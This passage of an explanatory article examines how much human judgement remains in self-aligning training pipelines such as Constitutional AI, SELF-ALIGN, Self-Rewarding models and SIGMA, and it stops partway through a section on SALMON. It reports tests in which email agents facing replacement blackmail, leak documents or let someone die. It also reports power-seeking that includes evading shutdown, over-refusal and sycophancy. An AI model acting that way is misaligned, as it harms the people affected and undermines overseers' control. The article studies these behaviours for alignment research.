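# Residual human judgement in self-aligning model training pipelines

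## What self-aligning training pipelines do and what they claim

In a self-aligning pipeline, a language model produces much of the data or feedback used to train itself or another copy of itself. Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers intend, for example by answering questions usefully and refusing to help with a burglary. Developers usually pay people to write good answers and compare a model's outputs. Self-aligning pipelines give much of that work to a model, and the researchers who build them report needing much less human supervision. Residual human judgement is what people still decide, directly or through earlier models, about which behaviour counts as better when the rest of the process is automated.

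### Where human labels enter ordinary training

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token, a word or part of one, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

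That further training is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that later work followed, which turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT.

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. Hired labelers wrote good answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts. The model then trained on them much as it had trained on web text, by predicting each next token. A human label is one person's answer, rating or preference attached to one training example. At this step, each label is a whole written answer.

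Preference comparisons come next. For some 33,000 prompts, labelers saw between four and nine responses from the model and ranked them. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each one gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used these to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. Training lowers the average, over all pairs, of the loss

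$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. The gap between two scores then gives the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first response to the second. A gap of 0 is a coin toss, and a gap of 1 corresponds to about 73%.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is roughly

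$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

in which $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the model after supervised fine-tuning. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, since optimisation without it tends to find answers that score well and read badly. The 31,000 prompts at this step carried no human labels at all. The labelers' preferences reach the model only through the reward model's scores.

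The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, explains that RLHF involves people because, where human judgement defines the task, developers can learn what to reward only by asking humans. A later alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on the preference pairs and needs no reward model.

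About 40 contractors labeled the data for InstructGPT, and they agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The researchers belong in that group because they screened the contractors, wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. A count of labels does not include that work.

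### The common loop

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, survey methods in which a model improves itself, and sort the work into acquiring data, selecting it, training on it, refining outputs at the time of use, and evaluation. In a pipeline meant for alignment the cycle usually runs like this:

1. Seeds. People choose some prompts, examples, topics or scenario categories to start from.
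2. Generated prompts. A model reads a few seeds and writes many more prompts of the same kind. Filters throw out duplicates and malformed ones.
3. Sampled responses. A model answers each prompt, often several times over, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
4. Judging and filtering. A model judge, which is a language model that developers have prompted to score or compare responses, applies a written criterion. The pipeline keeps the best answers, or pairs the best with the worst, and drops the rest. Some pipelines rely on the written principles to shape the answers as the model generates them, and do little judging afterwards.
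5. Training. The model trains on the surviving answers by supervised fine-tuning, or on the pairs by DPO or a reward model. Alternatively the judge's score serves directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.
6. Stopping. A preset number of rounds or a score on some test ends the process. Until then the new model goes back to generate the next batch.

Self-aligning pipelines use a model to do the writing and ranking that human labelers did for InstructGPT. People still supply the seeds, the text given to the judge, the starting model and the stopping rule.

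The word "self" suggests more independence than these pipelines need to have. Yang and colleagues caption their picture of the field "Humans only bootstrap the system", but their definition of autonomy allows outside teacher models, verifiers and reward models. It requires only that the loop run without continuing human annotation once someone has started it. The definition restricts when people act, so a loop would still be autonomous if a developer wrote out every criterion in advance, at any length.

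### Four pipelines and their claims

Four published pipelines fill in the loop in different ways. (Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which choose the training method as well, are a further case.)

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) describe the earliest of these pipelines. They start with an assistant that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. It answers prompts designed to provoke harmful output, critiques each answer against a written principle, and then revises it. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions. In a second stage, that model produces two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model picks the better one according to a principle. The researchers mix these choices with human choices about helpfulness to train a preference model (or reward model), then apply reinforcement learning as in RLHF. They claim to have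 trained a harmless assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs".

SELF-ALIGN starts from a base model rather than an RLHF-trained one. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) have the model generate instructions from seed prompts, then answer them with a list of written principles and a few demonstrations in its context. They fine-tune the base model on those answers with the principles and demonstrations removed, a step they call principle engraving. A final round of training makes the answers longer. They put the total human input at "fewer than 300 lines of annotations" (195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 demonstrations), compared with 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT.

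In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) use one model both to answer prompts and to grade the answers. They first fine-tune a base model on human-written instructions and answers, together with examples of how to grade an answer. In each round that follows, the model writes several answers to each new prompt and scores them, and is then trained with DPO on pairs made of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The resulting model answers and grades in the next round, so the grader also changes from round to round. They state that the method requires a base model and "a small amount of human-annotated seed data".

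Researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University released SIGMA (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) in October 2026. It starts from a Model Spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and why. A post-trained model, one that already works as an assistant, generates scenarios and turns them into matched pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ in one key fact, such as whether anyone has authorised an action, so the right behaviour differs too. The model also writes a rubric, a list of criteria, for each prompt. It then checks the tasks, answers them, and grades its answers against the rubric and the Model Spec. The grades either select examples for fine-tuning or serve as the reward. Zhang and colleagues say the method works "given only" a Model Spec and high-level prompts that define its goal.

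The four claims are hard to compare because they count different things. Bai and colleagues' claim covers one type of label. They also trained their preference model on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, as they disclose. Sun and colleagues compare lines with annotations, although a line may hold a general rule that affects every answer the model gives, while an annotation typically holds a single answer or verdict. Their figure of 77,000 for InstructGPT also looks like a count of prompts rather than labels, because it equals the sum of the three prompt sets above (13,000, 33,000 and 31,000), and the last of these had no labels. In Yuan and colleagues' claim, "small" means small compared with the very large preference datasets behind commercial models. The SIGMA claim concerns documents and prompts, for which there is no obvious unit.

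### Labels, labour and value specification

"Less human supervision" can mean at least three things: fewer labels, less labour (fewer hours and less money, whatever people spend them on), or less value specification. Value specification is any input that settles which behaviour counts as better, including a label, a rule, an example, a metric, or somebody's choice among several finished models.

The saving in labour per label is large and fairly well documented. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a preference label costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The human figure applies a Google Cloud price of $0.11 per 50 words to a 304-word example. The estimates exclude the costs of training annotators and setting up the model system. Lambert now puts the cost at about a dollar or more for a human label and under a cent for a model's.

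Using fewer human labels usually means less human labour, but not always. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, study HealthBench, a test of medical answers for which clinicians wrote a separate rubric for each of some 5,000 conversations. A model usually does all the marking, so no person labels a response, but writing the rubrics still took a good deal of expert time.

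Value specification can stay the same while the other two drop. A developer might have a model judge pick the better of two correct answers, one brief and one long and detailed, to each of 10,000 prompts. The judge's prompt includes the sentence "Prefer the briefer answer." A judge that follows instructions picks the brief answer every time, and a model trained on those choices becomes terse. If the developer changes the sentence to "Prefer the more detailed answer," the judge picks the long answer every time. Both runs use zero human labels and about a minute of labour, but the ranking of every pair is reversed. In the loss function above, swapping every winner with its loser has the same effect as replacing $r$ with $-r$, so the second run's reward model is the first one with its sign reversed.

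Suppose the developer had instead paid people for 10,000 labels and given them the same one-sentence rule. If they had followed it, the trained model would have come out much the same. The labels would have conveyed the developer's one decision, at greater expense and with some disagreement among the raters. A pipeline can therefore remove thousands of labels without removing any of the judgement behind them. But human labels add specification when no one can write the rule down, or when raters bring knowledge and tastes that the instructions leave out. A pipeline that drops those labels has to get that specification from somewhere else or go without it.

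Actual systems contain such a sentence. SALMON, a successor to SELF-ALIGN, uses a reward model that reads written principles when it judges responses. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reproduces one of these principles, "Concise", which calls for the necessary information "with brevity and clarity". According to *SALMON* (2023), "merely adjusting the principles" changes the reward model's preferences and, through them, the behaviour of the trained model. The researchers used this to make a model more helpful, more honest or more harmless, and to reduce false refusals. They call this "full control", which is more than a proof of concept can support. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) start from nearly the same case as the toy example. A customer service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs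 detail, so the same pair of answers should earn different rewards in the two settings. They tested existing reward models on principles that were new to those models, found that most adapted poorly, and trained one to follow whatever principle it receives.

How closely a judge follows the sentence therefore has to be tested, and the evidence is mixed. *GRP* (2025) reports an experiment that changed one word in the judge's goal, from "better" to "worse", and swapped the two verdict labels to match. Judges followed the reversed goal well enough to become more accurate, by 4 to 5 points with one simple prompt, and the stronger judges (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gained more than the weaker one. If the labels had not been swapped, the same edit would have reversed most of the rankings.

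Bagaria and colleagues found something close to the opposite with a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept the conversation and the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the rubric, which should have reversed the verdict. It did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some of the failures may be due to the reversed rubrics, which another small model wrote and the researchers checked by hand. The judge also passed or failed single answers and did not compare pairs. Still, in most cases the written criterion did not settle the verdict. The judge's own training presumably did, along with some noise. A pipeline whose judge ignores its instructions therefore still applies a standard, but that standard is whatever the judge learned earlier instead of the developer's stated preference, and nobody on the project may have examined it. Someone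 would still have to choose the standard for a more perceptive judge, because better perception "does not specify whose standards a judge should follow" (*JudgeProfile*, 2026).

Human raters also follow written instructions about what to prioritise. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues told the workers comparing models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas workers in Anthropic's earlier study had simply chosen the more harmless one. The gap in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller under the new instruction than in the earlier study. Bai and colleagues attributed this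 to the instruction, though they had also changed the supplier of workers.

The same distinction has come up in computer vision, where models learn from unlabeled images. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that training without labels can still involve human supervision. A photographer's choice to centre an object in the frame and a dataset creator's choice to include the picture both shape what the model learns. Lao wants researchers to state which parts of a method are label-free and which depend on human choices. He also limits his claim, because some of what a model learns without labels comes from the structure of the world, such as geometry and motion, and not from anyone's preferences. The same limit applies to language models, which may learn to add correctly without anyone having specified a value. The question of value specification arises only where a model could behave in more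 than one way and something has to settle which is better.

Constitutional AI moves the specification from human labels into written principles. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for the judging stage and drew one at random for each of 182,831 comparisons, an average of about 11,400 per principle. Some of the trained models were preachy and would reassure users that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and judged informally that the behaviour improved. RLHF would have required new labels, and they developed the method partly to avoid that delay. They say they aim to make human supervision more efficient, transparent and targeted, not to remove it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also classes Constitutional AI as a way to scale human supervision.

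If that is right, a pipeline with very few labels may give its designers more say over a model's values than RLHF did. As Bai and colleagues observe, no one can feasibly summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, and a developer who dislikes the result has no obvious line to edit. Sixteen principles can be read in a few minutes, and anyone with access to the file can change them in an afternoon.

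## How people choose the seeds that generate the training prompts

Principles and judges affect a model only through the prompts it trains on. In reinforcement learning, for example, training raises the model's average reward over a set of prompts,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{x} D(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of the training set that prompt $x$ makes up and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. A situation that never appears has $D(x)=0$ and adds nothing to the sum. Nothing corrects the model there directly, so it improves there only if what it learned elsewhere carries over.

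The choice of prompts can also change which behaviour training rewards most, even when the judge and its instructions stay the same. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for refusing a harmful request, 1 point for helping with a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. If every training prompt is harmful, a model that refuses everything averages 1, and training doesn't change it. If half of the prompts are harmless, the same model averages 0.5 and can improve only by learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Whoever picks the prompts therefore determines how much over-refusal lowers a model's average score.

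The prompts also determine which conflicts between values the model practices resolving. In a request for dangerous information, helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm to other people, and in a story where an assistant could hide its mistake from a supervisor, self-interest conflicts with honesty. A developer who thinks only of dangerous information may end up with 100,000 prompts, none about concealment. In a self-aligning pipeline a model writes most of the prompts, so people make these choices mainly through the seeds.

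### How Self-Instruct grows 175 tasks into 52,000

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) developed the expansion method in *SELF-INSTRUCT* that SELF-ALIGN and Self-Rewarding Language Models later adopted. They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. Of these, 25 are classification tasks, whose answers come from a small fixed set. The other 150 are open-ended, such as explaining how to do a given exercise.

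The people who chose the seeds aimed for a diverse and interesting range of uses, which involves some opinions about what an assistant is for. One seed task is to identify whether a speaker is a Democrat or a Republican from a political opinion. Another is "Return the SSN number for the person" (a US Social Security number). Both are listed as ordinary tasks, and a different group might have left them out.

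The base model GPT-3 then extended the list by repeating four steps:

1. The program picks eight instructions from the pool, six that people wrote and two that GPT-3 generated in earlier rounds.
2. GPT-3 receives them as a numbered list and continues it with new tasks. Showing a model a few examples in this way is called few-shot prompting.
3. A filter compares each new instruction with every instruction in the pool and keeps it only if the similarity is below 0.7. It also rejects instructions that mention images or graphs, which the model cannot process, and ones that are too short or too long.
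4. The survivors join the pool, and GPT-3 writes inputs and answers for them.

The pool grew to 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed, and generating the whole dataset cost around $600. Wang and colleagues say the process repeats until it reaches "a large number of tasks", so they decided when the pool was large enough.

The seeds keep their influence as the pool grows. By the end they make up only a third of one percent of the pool, but they still supply three quarters of the examples in every generation prompt, and each seed appears in about one prompt in 29. Wang and colleagues explain that coding tasks among the examples make new coding tasks more likely. The proportions can still shift, as they did for classification tasks, which were 14% of the seeds and 22% of the generated instructions.

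The similarity filter discards near-identical instructions, even when the one word that differs may change whether the assistant should help. Its measure, ROUGE-L, depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If that sequence has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual score is $2\ell/(m+n)$. "Explain how to pick the lock on my door" and "Explain how to pick the lock on her door" have nine words each and share eight, so they score 16/18, or 0.89. The filter would discard whichever instruction came later. This helps keep the topics varied, but it loses a useful contrast between the two requests. SIGMA builds such near-identical pairs on purpose.

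### What people supplied to four other pipelines

The other four pipelines differ greatly in how much text people supply at this stage, and in what form.

| Pipeline | What people supplied | What models generated from it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | 52,445 instructions |
| SELF-ALIGN | The same 175 tasks, and 20 types of adversarial instruction | 267,597 prompts from the tasks and 99,121 from the types |
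| Constitutional AI | 42,496 red-team prompts and 135,296 helpfulness prompts | 631,477 red-team prompts and 474,300 helpfulness prompts |
| Self-Rewarding | 3,200 prompts with answers | Prompts that yielded 10,906 preference pairs |
| SIGMA | 12 domains and 3 threat models | 935 scenarios, then 14,274 prompts |

Sun and colleagues devised the 20 adversarial instruction types for SELF-ALIGN by hand. They call an instruction adversarial if a model with fixed knowledge cannot answer it or may answer it with false statements. Their examples include questions that require legal expertise, real-time information or knowledge of future events. The base model generates topics for these types, such as water, and then writes instructions that fit a given type and topic. Each type is one short phrase and led to almost 5,000 prompts on average.

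The added types changed which of SELF-ALIGN's 16 written principles the model applied most often. For each prompt, the model picks the principles that apply. Sun and colleagues found that prompts generated from the 175 tasks drew heavily on the principles about reasoning, working step by step and creativity. With the same list of principles, prompts generated from the 20 types drew more on reciting relevant knowledge and giving balanced perspectives. If few prompts call for a principle, the model gets little training in applying it, however prominent it is in the document.

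Constitutional AI used 42,496 of the prompts that crowdworkers wrote to bait a model into saying harmful things, rather than into making errors. This practice is called red-teaming. A pretrained model, prompted with a few examples, wrote 140,335 more for the critique-and-revision stage. The reinforcement learning stage added another 491,142 generated prompts, which reduced the human-written share of red-team prompts from 23% to 6%.

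Workers wrote the more than 42,000 red-team prompts that the pipeline started from, each as a guess about where the model might do harm. This is consistent with the claim that Constitutional AI used no human labels identifying harmful outputs, because a prompt is not a judgement of an output. But a kind of harm that no worker thought of could enter the training set only by chance, through variation in what the pretrained model wrote.

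The refusal example shows why Bai and colleagues also had to include ordinary requests. In the supervised stage, they used 135,296 helpfulness prompts, all written by people, to keep the model as helpful as possible. Slightly more than half of the prompts in the final reinforcement learning set are red-team prompts. That proportion affects how cautious the model becomes, but it is not in the constitution.

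Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al.) takes its 3,200 seeds from Open Assistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. All are opening requests in English, paired with the answers that people ranked highest. The paper also uses human rankings from the same dataset to build 1,630 grading examples. It generates new prompts as Self-Instruct does, with six seed prompts and two generated ones in each list and the same filters, but uses a chat model to write them.

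These seeds therefore contain thousands of human quality judgements made before the project began. They also limit the situations covered, since no seed shows a user pushing back in a second message or writing in another language. The trained model improved on most categories of request but not on mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. A shortage of mathematical seeds could produce the same pattern, and scores by category cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

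### SIGMA's domains and threat models

People give SIGMA descriptions of situations and no example prompts. The 12 domains include health and medicine, creative writing, national security, and cultural heritage, each with a short account of its scope. Zhang and colleagues adapted them from another team's work on training beneficial models. The three threat models describe where a failure might come from:

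- Malicious user: someone asks for something that may be legitimate or harmful, depending on their role, intent or authorisation.
- Malicious environment: a web page, document or tool output contains an instruction that may be a real directive or an attack.
- Misaligned model: the assistant itself could gain by avoiding oversight or protecting its own goals.

Zhang and colleagues cross twelve domains with three threat models to get 36 combinations. For each threat model, a language model first writes contrasts of at most a dozen words, which pair what an honest actor does with what it might do instead. The model then turns each contrast into a scenario of one or two sentences, set in one domain. In a separate call, the same model removes scenarios that are unsuitable or repetitive. This process produced 935 scenarios, an average of 26 per combination, although it does not force equal numbers.

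From each scenario, the model then tries to build a pair of tasks for each of the Model Spec's eight sections. The 935 scenarios led to 7,480 attempts, of which 7,137 (about 95%) produced pairs that passed the pipeline's checks. The training set therefore has 14,274 prompts, two from each pair.

The human input is larger than it looks, because the generation prompts specify much more than topics. In the misaligned-model scenarios, the aligned option must be honest, transparent and "appropriately deferential", and it must involve a substantive decision, not merely a refusal. In the malicious-user scenarios, telling the good case from the bad one must require judgement about the context, which rules out openly harmful requests. Each scenario also needs some pressure against the right choice, such as its downsides or a person who is insisting. Each pair must contain one case where the assistant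 should help and one where it should decline, limit its help, check something or escalate, so half of the prompts call for straightforward help.

These are positions on how an AI system ought to behave, and some are open to dispute. A more cautious developer might want an assistant that refuses whenever it is unsure, and would then drop the rule against bare refusals. The full Model Spec is used only when the model builds tasks from the scenarios, so the values at the scenario stage come from the generation prompts, and someone who read only the Model Spec would miss them. Zhang and colleagues disclose these inputs as "high-level prompts" in their summary of the method, but that phrase understates what the prompts contain.

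In one published pair of prompts, an assistant manages data for an ecological monitoring project and runs faster when it keeps old data in memory. The project lead approves an analysis of some old data. In one version she also permits the assistant to keep the data afterwards, and it should do so. In the other she approves only a single analysis, and the assistant should drop the data once the analysis is done. The model invented the project and the scientists, but the conflict between a system's own performance and the limits of its authority is close to what people wrote in the misaligned-model description.

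### What happens when the seeds change

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on their generated tasks and another on about 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks that people had assembled for research. Each model did better than the other in the kind of situation its training data came from. On 119 research tasks that neither had seen, scored by word overlap with reference answers, the model trained on research tasks scored 49.5, the model trained on generated tasks 39.9, and GPT-3 without fine-tuning 6.8. On 252 new instructions about everyday uses, such as email and social media, human raters scored the model trained on generated tasks much higher than the one trained on research tasks.

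However, the everyday test was not independent of the seeds. Members of the same team wrote both the seeds and the 252 test instructions, and rated the answers. The seeds also resembled the everyday instructions more than they resembled the research tasks (average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.34 against 0.21). Some of the margin may therefore reflect the team's shared idea of what users want. If so, the experiment still shows the influence of seeds, because 175 tasks were enough to spread that idea through a dataset of 52,000.

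Generating more prompts from the same seeds stops helping fairly soon. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, performance on everyday instructions almost levelled off after 16,000 generated instructions, and performance on research tasks did so after a few hundred. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in 2026 when they varied the number of attempts per scenario. One of their tests, Agentic Misalignment, measures how often an email agent that is about to be replaced blackmails someone, leaks documents or lets someone die. The rate fell from 79.1% before training to 9.8% with one attempt per scenario (fewer than 935 pairs), and was 1.1%, 3.3% and 3.8% with two, four and eight attempts.

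Most of the benefit therefore came from covering each scenario once. All four runs used the same 935 scenarios, so the experiment cannot show which ones mattered. It also cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training, because each run made a single pass through its data and larger sets meant more training.

In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the same model write 14,976 prompts directly from the 12 domains and three threat models, without scenarios, matched pairs or a round of checking. For one baseline, the model answered these prompts with the Model Spec in its context and was then trained on its answers. Its Agentic Misalignment rate fell to 11.6%, against 3.8% for the equivalent version of SIGMA, so the baseline achieved about nine tenths of SIGMA's improvement on this test. When both methods used reinforcement learning, the rates were 25.1% for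 the baseline and 9.0% for SIGMA, and the baseline achieved about three quarters of the improvement.

That suggests the results on this test depend mostly on the short human descriptions, the Model Spec and the starting model, which both methods share. The comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on STAR-1, a set of safety prompts that other researchers had curated from diverse sources, with supervision from stronger models and added examples to limit over-refusal. The misalignment rate fell only to 27.2%, and scores for power-seeking and sycophancy (giving way when a user objects to a correct answer) hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that carefully curated safety data is not enough for broad gains. The situations in STAR-1 may well partly explain the weak result, but so may its small size (about 1,900 examples) and the influence of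 other models on its answers.

SIGMA's gains are largest on the tests that its threat models describe most closely. On Agentic Misalignment, where an agent can protect itself at other people's expense, the supervised version cut the failure rate by 95%. On a test of power-seeking that includes evading shutdown, it cut the rate by 65%, from 56.6% to 19.7%. SIGMA's description of a misaligned model covers both situations almost exactly. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model uses tools to carry out harmful requests, the harm score fell by about a third. On the sycophancy test, the share of wrong final answers fell by about an eighth, from 15.8% to 13.7%. None of the threat models describes a user who simply disagrees.

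This pattern is only suggestive, since the tests differ in difficulty and in how they measure failure. Retraining without the misaligned-model description would directly test how much the threat models matter.

SIGMA also shows that a model can improve in situations outside its training set. The training prompts were single messages that asked what the assistant would do, but the model also improved on agentic tests, where it acted over many turns with tools. The conflicts in the tests were often much the same as those in training, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a model would handle a conflict that nobody had thought to include.

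### Starting from fewer than 100 samples

Some self-alignment methods are described as needing no human-written instructions because they start instead from fewer than 100 samples from the target domain. This can be literally true if "instructions" means a list of rules or a set of tasks written for the purpose, but the samples are still seeds. People pick the domain, which determines where the model will be corrected, and the samples, which determine what counts as typical of that domain.

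If the samples include answers, they also specify behaviour. For example, if 50 medical questions all have answers that end by recommending a visit to a doctor, a model that imitates them will probably learn to make that recommendation, much as if someone had written it down as a rule. The model may also copy the answers' length and tone, which nobody meant to specify. Developers can take samples from an existing dataset instead of writing them, but other people wrote those samples, as they did for the Open Assistant seeds.

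A hundred is also not strikingly small compared with the 175 seed tasks of Self-Instruct, and parts of that pipeline used fewer. Self-Instruct used just 31 of its seed instructions to show GPT-3 how to recognise a classification task, and GPT-3 then sorted all the generated instructions on that basis.

A small set of samples leaves more for the model to fill in. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the 175 seeds alone, it did worse on everyday instructions than when they used the generated tasks, so generation added something the seeds lacked. What generation adds depends on the model's pretraining, and they warn that the gains may favour common tasks and that the loop may amplify social biases. Each seed also has more influence in a smaller set. With six human examples in every generation prompt, a badly chosen seed from a set of 90 affects one prompt in 15, about twice as many as one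 from the set of 175.

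## Written principles and worked demonstrations

Seeds determine which situations a model practises on. People define what it should do in those situations mainly through written specifications, such as a list of principles or a Model Spec, and demonstrations of good responses. Both are short compared with the data generated from them, but they influence the entire dataset because the pipeline puts some or all of their text in the model's context whenever it writes an answer.

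Most of these pipelines then remove the text before training. If $S$ is the text, $x$ a prompt and $\pi_0$ the model that writes the answers, training lowers

$$-\sum_x \log \pi(y_x \mid x), \qquad y_x \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid S, x).$$

The model in training, $\pi$, is given only $x$, so it learns to answer as $\pi_0$ did when $\pi_0$ also had the text $S$. Researchers call this context distillation. Rewriting one sentence of $S$ can change every term of the sum.

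### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. At this stage the model has learned only to be helpful, and it recommends an app. The program then adds a fixed request to identify anything in the answer that is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program adds another fixed request, to rewrite the answer without such content, and the model strongly advises against hacking and mentions possible legal trouble in a two-sentence reply. The pipeline attaches this reply to the original question and discards the first answer, the critique and both requests.

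Each principle consists of a critique request and a matching revision request. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this stage, separate from the 16 that guide the later judging. The program revises every answer four times, drawing one principle at random for each revision. The 182,831 prompts therefore lead to 731,324 revisions, or about 45,700 per principle.

The request in the wifi example was only to remove harmful content, so a bare refusal would have been enough, as would a suggestion to ask the neighbour for the password. The model added the disapproval and the legal warning without being asked, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of similar revisions will tend to add them too.

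Other results suggest that much of the improvement in harmlessness comes from the model's existing idea of harm. Large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and requested a revision directly, and many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Using more principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores, although Bai and colleagues expected it to make the answers more varied. These scores came from a preference model trained on human comparisons, so they would not reflect differences that human raters tend to overlook.

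### Rule selection in SELF-ALIGN

Constitutional AI applies a randomly drawn principle to an answer, whereas in SELF-ALIGN the model picks the principles before it answers, in a passage that Sun and colleagues call "internal thoughts".

In one of the researchers' five demonstrations, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. In its internal thoughts, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and decides to follow rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge). It answers that it cannot predict the president, says that Joe Biden was president when its knowledge ended, and recommends checking a current source. The researchers wrote the whole demonstration by hand, including the thoughts.

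For each new instruction, the base model receives the 16 numbered principles, the five demonstrations and the instruction, and continues the pattern. Given a question about next year's election, it would probably pick rule 12 again, because the demonstration is so similar. The choice is less predictable for a question about mixing two medicines, where the model could pick rule 2 (informative) and list the effects, or rule 1 (ethical) and discourage the user.

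This process produced 258,878 pairs of instructions and answers after filtering. Sun and colleagues removed the thoughts and the rest of the text before principle engraving. The resulting model scored higher on alignment benchmarks than the original base model did with the whole text in its context.

Assigning principles at random ensures that every principle gets used, but it can apply a principle about racism to a question about wifi. Letting the model choose should give a better fit, but the model may overlook one that applies. Sun and colleagues saw their trained model occasionally make up information, which violated the principles. They did not test the effect of adding or removing individual principles, leaving that for future work, so their results do not show how many of the 16 were necessary.

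The base model, LLaMA, also limited how much people could write, because it could process only 2,048 tokens at once. The principles and demonstrations took up about 1,800 of them, so the researchers capped the thoughts and the answer at 256 tokens together. A longer list of principles would have left even less room for answers.

### What demonstrations settle

Under SELF-ALIGN's ethics principle, the assistant should "actively discourage" users from illegal, immoral or harmful topics. The principle does not specify the wording or length of the answer, or how much related information to offer. Dromedary, the model that SELF-ALIGN produced, seems to have learned much of that from the demonstrations. When a user asks how to get into other people's online accounts, Dromedary begins "As an AI language model" and declines to give specific instructions, then continues "However, I can offer the following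 information" and ends with a numbered list. The demonstration about the president opens with the same five words, has almost the same "However" sentence, and also ends with a list.

Dromedary uses this format even where it fits badly. One test question is whether you can trust Asians. Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model, replies that it is important to judge people by their own actions. Dromedary says it cannot give a definitive answer, then lists polling figures on Americans' attitudes to Asians. The format suited the question in the demonstration, which the assistant had no way of answering, but this question has an easy answer.

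The format may not come only from the demonstrations. Sun and colleagues also trained the model on 910 examples that teach it to identify itself, and these could have contributed to the opening phrase. They adapted the examples from Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had trained on ChatGPT conversations. The total of fewer than 300 lines of annotation does not include these examples.

Demonstrations can affect length too. Dromedary needed its final round of training because its answers were too brief. For its successor, Dromedary-2, the researchers rewrote the demonstrations so that answers moved from a general statement to specifics and back to a general one. Dromedary-2 performed better than Dromedary, even without the additional round. But it was also built on a newer base model that could process about twice as much text, so the demonstrations cannot explain all of the improvement.

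A demonstration may also determine when the model refuses, sometimes without its author intending it. A principle against assisting crime leaves open whether the model should explain how lock picking works. If a demonstration explains this in full, the model will probably treat questions about alarms and safes similarly, though the author may have wanted only to show what a well-organised answer looks like.

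SIGMA uses no human-written demonstrations, so its developers specified how the model should answer in the prompt used to generate training answers. The prompt tells the model to cite the relevant parts of the Model Spec, to follow it even when doing so has downsides, and to aim for the shortest adequate reply. The Model Spec itself contains no such instruction about length.

### How SALMON puts principles into the reward model

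*SALMON* gives the principles to the reward model as part of its input, whereas Constitutional AI uses them to shape the reward model's training data but does not include them in its input. The complete *SALMON* pipeline uses six demonstrations and 31 principles, 17 for an improved version of SELF-ALIGN and 14 for the new stage.

To create training data for the reward model, a language model compares two responses, A and B, under each principle $p$ separately. The strength of its preference is

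$$s_p = \log P(\mathrm{A} \mid p) - \log P(\mathrm{B} \mid p),$$

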